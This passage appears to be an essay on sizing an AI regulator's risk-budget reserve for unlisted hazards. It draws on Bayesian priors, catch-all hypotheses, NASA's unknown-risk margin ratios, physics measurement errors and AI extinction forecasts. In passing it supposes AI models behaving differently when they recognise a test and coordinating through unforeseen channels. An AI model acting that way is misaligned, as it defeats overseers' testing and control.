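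Kaplan and Garrick would object that analysts aren't free to choose any prior they like. They held that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probabilities, and that the prior should express real background knowledge. This is reasonable for their main example, the rate at which a turbine at a particular power plant shuts down unexpectedly, because analysts know how the turbine works and can consult the records of similar plants. But nobody knows how an undescribed hazard works, and Kaplan and Garrick note that it has no recorded occurrences at the other plants either. Two rational people might agree that they know almost nothing about its rate, but they would still need a prior, and the table shows how much the result depends on which prior they choose to represent knowing almost nothing.

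A statistician can avoid the prior by calculating an upper bound on the rate from the number of years without an event. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the probability of seeing no events in T years falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, or roughly 3/T. After five years without an event, the bound is 0.6 per year, which rules out very little. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 per year would require about 30,000 years without an event, and lowering it to 40 in a million would require about 75,000.

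Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, makes the same point about testing a chemical at low doses. If none of a hundred mice falls ill, the experiment shows that the true rate of illness isn't high, but it would take thousands of mice to tell which of many much lower rates is the right one. Kaplan advises using the whole wide probability curve for the rate in the decision unless other evidence is available. A reserve stated as a single number would discard most of that curve.

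Industries with many similar installations can build up experience faster. Three hundred comparable plants running for a century would supply 30,000 plant-years. AI developers can't count copies this way, because a thousand copies of one model may share the same flaw and so aren't a thousand independent tests. A new model may be able to do things that none of its predecessors could, so five accident-free years with weaker models would be poor evidence about a stronger one. If the budget covers the annual risk from all AI in the world, there is also only one history to observe.

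### A record that is empty by construction

Years without an event may not be evidence of low risk for category N + 1, although the calculation so far assumes they are. Kaplan and Garrick explain that the category's count is zero at every plant because analysts would have listed any scenario that had happened. The count would therefore be zero however dangerous the unlisted hazards were.

Suppose an industry has operated for forty years and had four disasters that were missing from its list of hazards when they happened. After each one, the analysts added the scenario to the list, so the category "everything else" now has no recorded events. With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives a mean rate of 1/40 per year. If the analysts count all four surprises, the same prior gives (1 + 4)/40, or 1/8 per year. Moving each surprise to the list has therefore cut the estimated rate of surprises to a fifth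 of what it would otherwise be.

In terms of Bayes' theorem, the mistake is in the likelihood. If analysts always move a scenario out of the category after it occurs, the probability of finding the category empty is 1 whatever the value of λ. Multiplying the prior by 1 leaves it unchanged, so analysts learn nothing about λ from finding the category empty.

They can fix the method by keeping dated copies of the list and counting an event as a surprise if it was missing from the copy in use at the time. Category N + 1 then has a real record, which could include failures. The sealed envelope in the betting example works the same way.

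How much this flaw matters depends on the technology. In an old industry with several past surprises, it could make the estimate far too low. If no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe as large as those the budget covers, nobody has moved such an event to the list, and the zero is correct. But that zero covers only a few years, so it is no better evidence of the rate than the five quiet years in the table.

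Even with a dated record, the rate of surprises may have changed since. It may now be lower, because a scenario leaves the category once it has caused a surprise or analysts have identified it in advance. New technology can also add scenarios. Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to an unrecorded species. Steele and Stefánsson cite work by Sandy Zabell that extends statistical inference to such cases. But a safety analyst has very few catastrophes to work with, while a biologist may have thousands of catches. The analyst could count smaller incidents instead, but would then have to assume that hazards overlooked in minor accidents are a good guide to those overlooked in major ones.

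The extra category did not end the original criticism. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a speech to other risk analysts 37 years later, Garrick (2018) still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He proposed extending the list so that nuclear assessments would cover more about recovery from accidents, damage to surrounding infrastructure, and sabotage. Analysts already knew how to do much of this, he said, but too many decision-makers were content to do only what the regulations required. These are mostly known omissions, so filling them in would not show how large a reserve should be.

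### The catch-all problem

Philosophers of science have a similar difficulty with theories that nobody has invented. Bayes' theorem can give the probability of a theory only if the theories under comparison include every possibility. Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consisted of particles or waves. Scientists could not be sure that either theory was true, so a proper calculation needs a third hypothesis, that both are false. This is called the "catchall hypothesis", a name Salmon credits to the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony.

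To use the catch-all in Bayes' theorem, a scientist needs its prior probability and its likelihood, which is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the catch-all were true. The wave theory predicts what should happen when light passes through two narrow slits, but "some other theory" predicts nothing in particular, because it could be any of countless theories that make different predictions.

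Extending one of Salmon's examples shows how much this matters. A factory's new machine makes 5,000 can openers a day, of which 1% are defective, and its old machine makes 1,000, of which 3% are defective. Each day, the new machine therefore makes 50 defective openers and the old one makes 30. If an inspector picks up a defective opener, the probability that it came from the new machine is 50/80, or 5/8.

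Now suppose that another 100 openers reached the pile from an unidentified source. If 1% of them are defective, the probability that the inspector's opener came from the new machine falls only slightly, to 50/81, or 62%. If all of them are defective, it falls to 50/180, or 28%. The inspector knows nothing about the source and so has no basis for choosing between these answers. The inspector can still say that the opener is more likely to have come from the new machine than the old one, by 5 to 3, because the unidentified source doesn't affect that comparison.

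In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) concludes that the catch-all's likelihood creates severe difficulties for anyone judging a scientific theory by itself, and recommends comparing theories with one another instead. The same approach would let a regulator say that an AI-assisted biological attack is more likely than an attack on infrastructure. It wouldn't help with a reserve, because a budget limits the total probability of catastrophe, including catastrophe from hazards nobody has thought of, which the comparison leaves out.

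Savage had argued over the same problem with the British statistician George Barnard in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015). Barnard said that scientists can never list every hypothesis. Savage answered, much as Kaplan and Garrick did later, that adding "something else" always completes the list. He acknowledged that the likelihood of data under this hypothesis would be particularly vague, but said the method would be workable if "you can tell yourself in good faith" that "something else" was rather improbable.

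That condition is a problem for an AI reserve, which people want because they are not confident that the catch-all's probability is small. Savage thought it was very small, so he could usually ignore the vagueness. Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, called the probability of other hypotheses ε, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity. Barnard remarked that it could be anything up to 1 and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance".

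Lindley didn't mind what the value was, as long as it wasn't 1, because scientists could still calculate probabilities on the assumption that the truth is somewhere on their list. Barnard replied that two such probabilities may not be comparable if they rest on different lists. This matters when a regulator compares developers. If two companies each report a known risk of 60 in a million, but one has searched for hazards much more thoroughly, the two figures don't mean the same thing, and adding a reserve of 40 in a million to each would hide the difference.

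Kaplan and Garrick's category avoids part of Barnard's objection. An unspecified theory of light gives no probability for the result of an experiment, but if unlisted hazards strike at a specified rate λ, the probability that they cause no catastrophe in a period of length T is e^(−λT). Analysts only have to recognise a catastrophe and check whether its cause was on the list, so they don't need to know in advance what the hazards are.

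The same difficulty arises when analysts try to use any other evidence. Suppose a model passes a demanding safety test. To update the probability of an unlisted catastrophe, analysts would have to know how likely the model was to pass if it posed a danger nobody had thought of. They can't know this, because the danger might have nothing to do with the test. Most safety work has the same limitation, so a developer could do a great deal of it without giving analysts a calculable reason to change the reserve. Evidence that bears on many routes to catastrophe at once is more useful. For example, METR's reviewers argued that Anthropic's models were too limited to carry out a complex plan undetected, although analysts would still have to judge how many of the unlisted routes require such a plan.

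### Models of people who know their list is incomplete

Economists and philosophers have more recently built formal models of people who expect to discover possibilities they can't yet describe, which they call "awareness of unawareness". In these models, such a person can still reason consistently and assign a definite probability to the unknown.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) starts with the actions a person could take and the consequences the person can describe, then adds one more consequence, "none of the above". With two actions and two describable consequences, each action has three possible results, so the world has 3 × 3 = 9 possible states. The person can describe four of them completely. The other five involve an unknown consequence from at least one action.

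Karni and Vierø, like Savage, derive the probabilities of these five states from people's choices. They allow only bets that people can describe in their current language and settle afterwards. For example, a person might compare two tickets with the same prize. One pays if at least one of the actions could have a consequence outside the current list. The other pays with a known chance, which the experimenter adjusts until the person has no preference between the tickets. That chance is the person's probability of the unknown, and it is unique if their preferences satisfy Karni and Vierø's conditions.

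The probability of an unlisted outcome can differ from one action to another. In their example, a captain sailing from Spain to India can take the familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope or try sailing west. The captain believes the familiar route can end only in safe arrival or shipwreck, but the western route might lead to something else. This makes precise the qualification that Kaplan and Garrick's first answer needs. Every action may have unlisted outcomes, but a person can reasonably think them more probable for some actions than for others.

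Karni and Vierø's "none of the above" stands for any unforeseen consequence, including good ones such as the effect of penicillin on infections, which is one of their examples of a discovered consequence. An unknown hazard in a risk budget, by contrast, is an unforeseen way of reaching an outcome that people can already describe, such as the deaths of a large number of people. The regulator's bet is therefore easier to define than theirs, but a probability for "something unforeseen" would not be a probability for an unforeseen catastrophe.

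When the person in the model discovers a third consequence, the nine states become sixteen. Under Karni and Vierø's conditions, the old, fully described states keep the same relative probabilities. In the invented budget, the three listed hazards would therefore stay in the ratio 30 to 20 to 10 after a fourth was discovered. But the probability of further surprises may fall, rise or stay the same, and regulators would have to judge which case is most like theirs. Explorers who found a new region of the Earth had fewer left to find, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions nobody had thought to ask.

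Steele and Stefánsson doubt that even the ratios must stay fixed. They argue that discovering a new possibility can provide evidence about old ones, and they accept the rule only when it doesn't. For example, if researchers discovered that AI systems could coordinate through a channel nobody had considered, they might reasonably raise the probability of losing control of a system relative to that of a biological attack.

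Steele and Stefánsson use a "subjective" catch-all, which stands for whatever a person suspects they have left out, because a person can't easily conceive of every possibility that everyone has missed. Their main example is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead under every outcome they can describe and still decide against it because of outcomes they can't. Those preferences can be consistent, and if they are, an observer can infer that the policymaker expects the unknown outcomes to be bad enough, and probable enough, to outweigh the rest. The decision alone doesn't show how much of this is due to probability and how much to expected severity.

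Steele and Stefánsson offer one test a regulator could apply. If people expect to become more aware without becoming less rational or less well informed, their present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Suppose a regulator puts the risk from hazards missing from today's list at 40 in a million, but thinks that after a year's search for them it is equally likely to put that same risk at 20 or at 100. The average is 60, so the regulator should already be using 60. Steele and Stefánsson support the rule with a version of de Finetti's argument that someone who breaks it will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose.

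The test can expose a figure that the regulator doesn't believe, but it can't show that a figure is right, because it places no limit on what the regulator may expect to think later. A regulator who expected an average of 4 could consistently use 4, and even zero is allowed. In Karni and Vierø's earlier models, people always believed that their current list was complete, and the newer theory includes such people as a special case. Steele and Stefánsson mention an argument by the philosopher Chloé de Canson that a rational person would always leave some probability for the unknown, but they don't require this in their own model.

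These theorists use experience to set the size of the probability. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policymaker might expect the worst of the unknown because the unforeseen results of major technological changes have been harmful in the past. They also cite a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which people base the probability of the unknown on how often their awareness has proved limited before. NASA does something similar for spacecraft, basing its margin ratios on the failures of earlier systems.

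## Can the record of other technologies supply the number?

Rockets fail often enough for engineers to compare the risk analysts could have known about beforehand with the risk later revealed by accidents. Benjamin and colleagues made this comparison in a NASA-funded study, which they presented in 2014 and later expanded. They used data from the Space Shuttle, earlier launch vehicles, nuclear reactors and military equipment. They concluded that, for complex systems with little or no operating experience, the risk from unknown and underappreciated hazards is typically about four times the risk from known ones.

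### The Shuttle in hindsight

The Shuttle had only two fatal accidents, too few to show how its risk changed from flight to flight. Benjamin and colleagues therefore relied on a detailed risk model that NASA built after the Columbia accident. Other analysts had already used the model to estimate in hindsight the chance of losing the crew on each earlier flight, given the Shuttle's design at the time of that flight. They estimated a chance of 1 in 12 for the first flight.

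Benjamin then recalculated the risk as though neither accident had happened, replacing the model's early figures for debris strikes and for catastrophic failure of the solid rocket motors with the much lower figures from the end of the programme. The method assumes that an analyst in 1981 would have thought these two hazards about as small as they became after NASA worked on them. That is plausible, given how confident the engineers were, but nobody can check it.

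The difference between the two calculations is the risk that analysts would have missed. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the total risk was about five times the known risk, so the margin ratio was 4. Before the 87th flight, the total was about three times the known risk, so the ratio was 2.

The total risk did not fall steadily. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. NASA then stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank, to comply with a federal directive, and the new foam caused many more debris strikes. These strikes raised the total risk by about 80% in a system that had already flown more than 85 times.

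### Rockets, reactors and military equipment

Older launch vehicles failed so often that Benjamin and colleagues could count failures directly. They collected data on 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Across these systems, about 28% of the first five launches failed, roughly four times the rate for all launches (about 7%).

They studied three families of rocket more closely, estimating each family's early failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures. The American Atlas had ten failures in its first 19 launches, a rate of 53%. The engineers attributed a later drop in this rate by a factor of about 3 to removing unknown and underappreciated hazards, and a further drop by a factor of 1.6 to controlling known ones better. On these figures, the known hazards alone would have caused about 18% of early launches to fail, and the mature rocket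 failed about 11% of the time.

The Soviet Union developed the Soyuz and Molniya rockets under extreme time pressure, and their total early risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Delta, the total early risk was almost the same as the known risk. Its designers started from the Thor rocket, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

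These ratios are rougher than the Shuttle's. Most of the early rockets had no formal risk analysis, so the engineers had to infer the "known" risk afterwards. They also acknowledge that other statistical methods give significantly different early failure rates, some higher and some lower.

Benjamin and colleagues could use a real forecast for nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at an American reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the forecast rate.

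Three accidents are weak evidence for a precise multiple. If the forecast had been right for every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.75, with a 4% chance of three or more. The comparison also sets an American forecast against a worldwide record that includes Chernobyl, whose reactor was of a Soviet design that the study had not analysed. The multiple also depends on the period chosen. Benjamin and colleagues point out that two of the accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the forecast rate. In the next 11,000 reactor-years, the rate was less than twice the forecast. The industry may have learned from its accidents, but the drop could also be due to chance.

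The reactor record comes closer than the Shuttle's to measuring what a list of hazards leaves out. Of the three accidents, Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. At Three Mile Island, poor control room instruments misled the operators, a factor the 1975 study had not included. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. The ratio of accidents outside the analysis to accidents inside it is therefore 2. However, analysts knew that operators could make mistakes, so the two accidents outside the analysis were not pure unknowns.

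The military and industrial data are less direct, because they show only how much failure rates fell as equipment matured. The early rate was up to 12 times the mature rate for some hydro-mechanical devices, and up to 6 times for US Army systems such as helicopters and missiles. The engineers assumed that better technology explained a factor of 2 in each case, roughly as it had for the Shuttle's known risks. They attributed the remaining factors of 6 and 3 to hazards that people had missed or underestimated, which gives margin ratios of 5 and 2.

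### From the ratios to a reserve

Benjamin and colleagues turned these results into guidelines for choosing a margin ratio before a new system starts operating. A regulator can convert any of their ratios into a share of a risk budget. If the known risk is K and the margin ratio is r, the missing risk is rK and the total is K + rK, or (1 + r)K. The share of the total that the regulator must hold back is therefore

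rK / (1 + r)K = r / (1 + r).

The table applies this formula to the invented budget, in which the known hazards total 60 in a million and the regulator tolerates 100.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main evidence | Total risk if known risk is 60 | Share held back | Ceiling on known risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and signs that its risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights | 60 | 0% | 100 |
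| About 1 | New system with mild time pressure at most, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, and no significantly new technology or scaling beyond experience | Delta, first 75 flights | 120 | 50% | 50 |
| About 2 | New technology or scaling beyond experience, with either moderate time pressure and weaker safety priorities, or significant time pressure but safety first and inclusive management | Atlas, first 75 flights; Shuttle, if it had had the improvements made after Columbia | 180 | 67% | 33 |
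| About 4 | New technology or scaling beyond experience, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, and a tendency towards hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights; reactors and human error, anecdotally | 300 | 80% | 20 |
| Up to 9 | New technology or scaling well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, and highly hierarchical management | Soyuz/Molniya, first 75 flights | 600 | 90% | 10 |

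The invented system could not operate at its present known risk of 60 under any of the ratios for a new system. The regulator's ratio of two thirds is lower than the one the engineers recommend even for a cautious new project that uses familiar technology.

A regulator can also work backwards from a reserve to the ratio it implies. A reserve that takes up a share s of the budget implies a ratio of s / (1 − s), so a reserve of 10% implies a ratio of about 0.11. That would mean analysts have already found nine tenths of the risk. The guidelines contain no ratio that low for a new system.

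The guidelines are less exact than the table suggests, and Benjamin and colleagues say they are meant to indicate typical magnitudes, not to prescribe a value for every case. Some entries are plainly judgements. The engineers found that Delta's total early risk was roughly equal to its known risk, which would make its ratio about 0, yet they cite Delta to support a ratio of 1. Whether a project gets a 2 or a 4 can depend on whether somebody calls its time pressure "moderate" or "significant". Part of the evidence for a ratio of 2 is a hypothetical Shuttle. In the 2014 version by Benjamin and colleagues, its managers had made safety their top priority, while in the later version it had the improvements made after Columbia.

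### Do the ratios apply to AI?

The ratios include both unknown and underappreciated hazards, but a strict reserve is meant to cover only the unknown ones. If AI analysts had listed every important hazard but underestimated some, a ratio of 4 might correctly describe their total error even though the right reserve for unknown hazards was close to zero. The record therefore supports a general safety margin better than it supports a reserve.

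Benjamin and colleagues say the ratios also apply only if the estimate of known risk comes from a full analysis and is consistent with the results for similar systems with long operating records. For the Shuttle, a contractor's assessment in 1982 put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, while another in 1983 put it at about 1 in 35. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, reports that NASA's official estimate before Challenger was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Compared with the hindsight figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight, the 1983 estimate was too low by a factor of about 3, and the official one by a factor of more than 8,000, which is more than any margin ratio in the table could correct.

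AI has no comparable operating record for checking an estimate of known risk, and multiplying a bad estimate by a ratio makes the problem worse, because a developer who underestimates the known risk also gets a smaller reserve. Suppose the known risk in the invented budget is 60 in a million, but an optimistic developer reports 6. At a ratio of 4, the regulator would add 24 for missing hazards and approve the system with a total of 30. An honest developer who reported 60 would have 240 added and fail with a total of 300.

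Even with a good estimate, the ratio of missing to known risk stays constant only if developers use generic measures that reduce both in the same proportion. If the ratio is 4, a developer could meet the target of 100 by cutting known risk from 60 to 20, which should also cut missing risk from 240 to 80. But if the developer did this by blocking the listed hazards one at a time, the missing risk might stay at 240. The total would then be 260, although the regulator's formula would give 100.

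The choice of cases may have made the ratios too high. In the 2014 version, Benjamin and colleagues say they looked at programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses. This was practical, because accidents reveal that analysts missed something, but it would have left out any technology that never produced a serious surprise. Some new rockets also did well from the start, including the Shuttle and the Ukrainian Zenit, which each had no failures in their first five launches.

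Rockets also differ from AI in a way that could make the ratios too low, or at least mean they should apply for longer. Rockets became safer because engineers could study each failure, correct its cause and launch again. In the rocket and Shuttle data, the total chance of loss fell by half after about 40 flights. Society could not treat AI catastrophes this way if each one killed thousands of people, and some might leave nobody able to correct the cause. Developers can learn from smaller incidents, but only about hazards that show up in them. Developers also replace their models often, so if each new model counted as a new system, it might never reach the 125 uses that would justify a ratio of 0.

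Cheap testing could partly make up for this. A complete spacecraft is usually too expensive to test often under real flight conditions, but a developer can run an AI model through a very large number of trials before releasing it. These trials could reveal many hazards of the kind that a rocket engineer would discover only in flight. They would be less useful for finding hazards that arise only once the model is in widespread use, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

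The engineers' account of what makes a ratio high may apply to AI better than the ratios themselves. They drew on studies of past accidents to identify seven factors:

- complex interactions between parts of a system
- scaling a design beyond what its makers understand
- new technology, or a new use of old technology
- priorities other than safety and reliability
- hierarchical management
- responsibility spread across organisations without adequate oversight
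- pressure to meet schedules and budgets.

Frontier AI is clearly new technology, and its developers scale their systems beyond what they understand, as Anthropic's trouble with its sixfold buffer showed. Competition also puts them under time pressure, as Anthropic's retreat from its commitment on absolute risk suggests. Outsiders find it harder to judge whether a company's managers put safety ahead of the schedule or listen to junior staff, and the answer probably differs between companies.

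By the engineers' criteria, a frontier developer that really did put safety first might qualify for a ratio of 2. One that gave its schedule equal weight would get a 4, and a reckless one might get a 9. The regulator would therefore have to hold back between 67% and 90% of the budget. This is a reason to distrust a small reserve, but it doesn't show that any particular large one is correct. Benjamin and colleagues considered seven factors but derived their ratios from only four families of space vehicle, so they could not separate the factors' effects. People can also reasonably dispute whether rockets belong in the same reference class as AI.

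The factors might still be useful in a rule. If a regulator lowered a developer's ratio from 4 to 2 because the developer had slowed its schedule and given its safety staff more authority, the ceiling on known risk would rise from 20 to 33. Such a rule would give developers a reason to make changes that probably protect against unlisted hazards too. NASA's scheme, as Dezfuli and colleagues describe it, already allows a smaller margin for such changes.

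### Unsuspected errors in physics

A second body of evidence comes from scientific measurement. A physicist who measures a constant also reports an uncertainty, the range within which the true value probably lies. Decades later, others can check that range against a much more accurate value.

Henrion and Fischhoff did this kind of check in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, first published in 1986). The blog Overcoming Bias summarises their results. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the accurate values fell outside the original 98% ranges, when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the proportion outside was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%.

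Much of the trouble comes from systematic errors, such as a flaw in an instrument that pushes every reading in the same direction. Taking more readings doesn't remove the error, and a physicist who doesn't suspect it will leave it out of the reported uncertainty. Such an error resembles an unknown hazard more closely than the Shuttle's foam does, because it may come from a source that nobody has identified.

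Shlyakhter (1994) proposed using past errors to correct new risk assessments. He compared old and new measurements of the same physical quantities and examined projections of national populations and the US energy sector. He described the large errors with an exponential distribution and used the historical data to set how quickly their probability falls as they get larger. It falls much more slowly than under the normal distribution, or bell curve, which analysts often assume and which makes very large errors extremely rare.

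For illustration, suppose the chance of an error larger than x times the reported standard error is e^(−x). An error of more than three standard errors then has a probability of about 5%, compared with 0.3% on the bell curve. For five standard errors, the exponential gives 0.7%, about 12,000 times the probability on the bell curve. (Particle physicists have their own protection against this problem, a convention that they claim a discovery only when a result is at least five standard errors from what they would otherwise expect.)

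A regulator could use this method to set a safety margin. Suppose analysts estimate the known risk at 60 in a million, with a standard error of 20. The limit of 100 in a million is then two standard errors above the estimate. On the bell curve, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit is about 2.3%. On the illustrative exponential curve, it is about 6.8%, assuming that errors in both directions are equally likely. To bring that chance back to 2.3%, the regulator would have to widen the gap between the estimate and the limit from 40 to about 62 by lowering the ceiling on known risk to about 38.

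This calculation has a clearer statistical basis than the margin ratios, and it would help correct for analysts' overconfidence about the hazards on their list. But it starts from the error that the analysts report, so a very small reported error would still produce a very small margin. It is also of little use for entirely separate hazards. A physicist who overlooks a source of error is still measuring the right constant, but the risk from an unlisted hazard may have no connection with the estimate for biological attacks. The regulator also cannot turn the 7% and 2% from particle physics into a margin ratio, because those figures measure how often estimates were wrong, not how much risk they missed.

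### How NASA handles missing risk now

NASA had reason to take the margin ratios seriously. Benjamin and colleagues report that the agency's independent safety panel, in its 2014 annual report, warned that the actual risk of NASA's new rocket and crew capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially in early flights. The panel wanted a "healthy margin" between the calculated figure and the limit. NASA (2014) included the ratios in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*, with a worked example for missions to low Earth orbit.

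More recent NASA documents keep the idea of missing risk but rely more on judgement. *Understanding Risk*, a training presentation (Skow, 2024), defines the total risk to an objective as the sum of the individual risks plus "U/U risk", meaning unknown and underappreciated risk. The formula does not include a value for U/U risk.

*Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) lets the NASA office that commissions a mission set its risk limits in numbers or in words. Dezfuli and colleagues warn that a calculated probability is never enough to show that a mission meets those limits, because the analysis may be incomplete. The organisation building the system must present a wider argument, backed by evidence, for NASA's independent technical experts to review.

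One question in the guidance is whether the builder has considered how novelty, complexity, tight budgets and schedule pressure could create unknown or underappreciated risks. Benjamin and colleagues used much the same factors to choose a ratio. Under the guidance, designers should also protect against such risks with margins, redundancy and high-quality work. But its model requirements for projects don't include a standard margin ratio, so a NASA project team can follow them without assigning a number to the hazards it may have missed.

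## Is a number without solid evidence false precision?

NASA's current guidance lets a project team protect against hazards it may have missed without putting a number on them. Critics of numerical reserves want AI regulators to take the same approach. They regard a figure such as 40 in a million as false precision, too exact or too authoritative for the evidence behind it. A regulator can easily make the figure less exact by rounding 38.7 to 40. Its authority is harder to reduce, because a developer must obey the rounded figure too, even if nobody can show that 4 or 400 would be less accurate.

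### An argument about extinction forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasts of human extinction carry too much weight in policy. They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts the open release of AI models because of a probability must therefore be able to explain that probability to the public, which requires an explanation from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has justified these particular probabilities, though they largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a guide to a company's own decisions.

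Forecasters usually justify a probability using similar past cases, known as a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing different past data might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps judge whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

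Forecasters can sometimes do without close precedents if they can deduce the answer from a theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers can extrapolate to large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance, for which no comparable theory exists. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions tenuous and note that such estimates don't address loss of control.

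Researchers have made some progress on theory since then, though only for hazards they can describe. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, review models that divide an AI-assisted cyberattack into steps and estimate the probability of each. They find no consensus on the best methods. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify how their systems might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in settings too open-ended for anyone to do this fully.

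Without precedents or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at what they considered the best exercise of this kind, a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too low to tell apart from zero on the published graph. The experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

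### Could a good track record settle it?

People often trust a forecaster who can't fully explain a judgement but has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that a good track record doesn't justify this trust when the forecast is about a rare event.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they judge, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates the rarest risks, perhaps enormously. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would we need before we could tell from their scores with 95% confidence?

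Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of events that fall below the floor. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this score, F's advantage on those events is roughly proportional to ε, so its average advantage over all events is proportional to ε². Under the Brier score, which squares the error, the average advantage is proportional to ε³. Each score has a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts the averages vary by chance by roughly √(0.1/N). Detecting F's advantage therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million and about a trillion forecasts, respectively.

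If G's floor were 100 in a million, which is the entire invented budget, the same formulas would give an absurd 10¹⁶ forecasts for the logarithmic score and 10²⁴ for the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". An examiner could look only at the occasions when G said 1%, rather than compare average scores. The true probabilities on those occasions average 0.5%, and two or three thousand cases would usually be enough to detect the difference. Such cases make up 1% of G's forecasts, so the examiner would need 200,000 to 300,000 forecasts in all, hundreds of times fewer than the calculation suggests. A bigger exaggeration is easier to detect. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, the forecast would look doubtful, because at least one would happen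 about 95% of the time if 1% were correct.

This method doesn't justify a reserve. An examiner would need about 75,000 independent cases without an event to reject a forecast of 40 in a million, just as a regulator would need about 75,000 years without one. The cases would also have to come from other subjects, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

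Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages high forecasts because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the upper part of a range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but find them less persuasive. They place the burden of proof on people who want restrictive policies.

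### Have the forecasts come closer together?

The tournament is now four years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 follow-up in which 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned discussed it for two months. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group at 20%.

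The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's survey of May and June 2026. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in 2023.

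| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.25% to 12% (middle half) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Near 0% to 1% (middle half) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | 0% to 70% (middle 90%) |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% | – |
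| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 10% | – |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% (middle 90%) |

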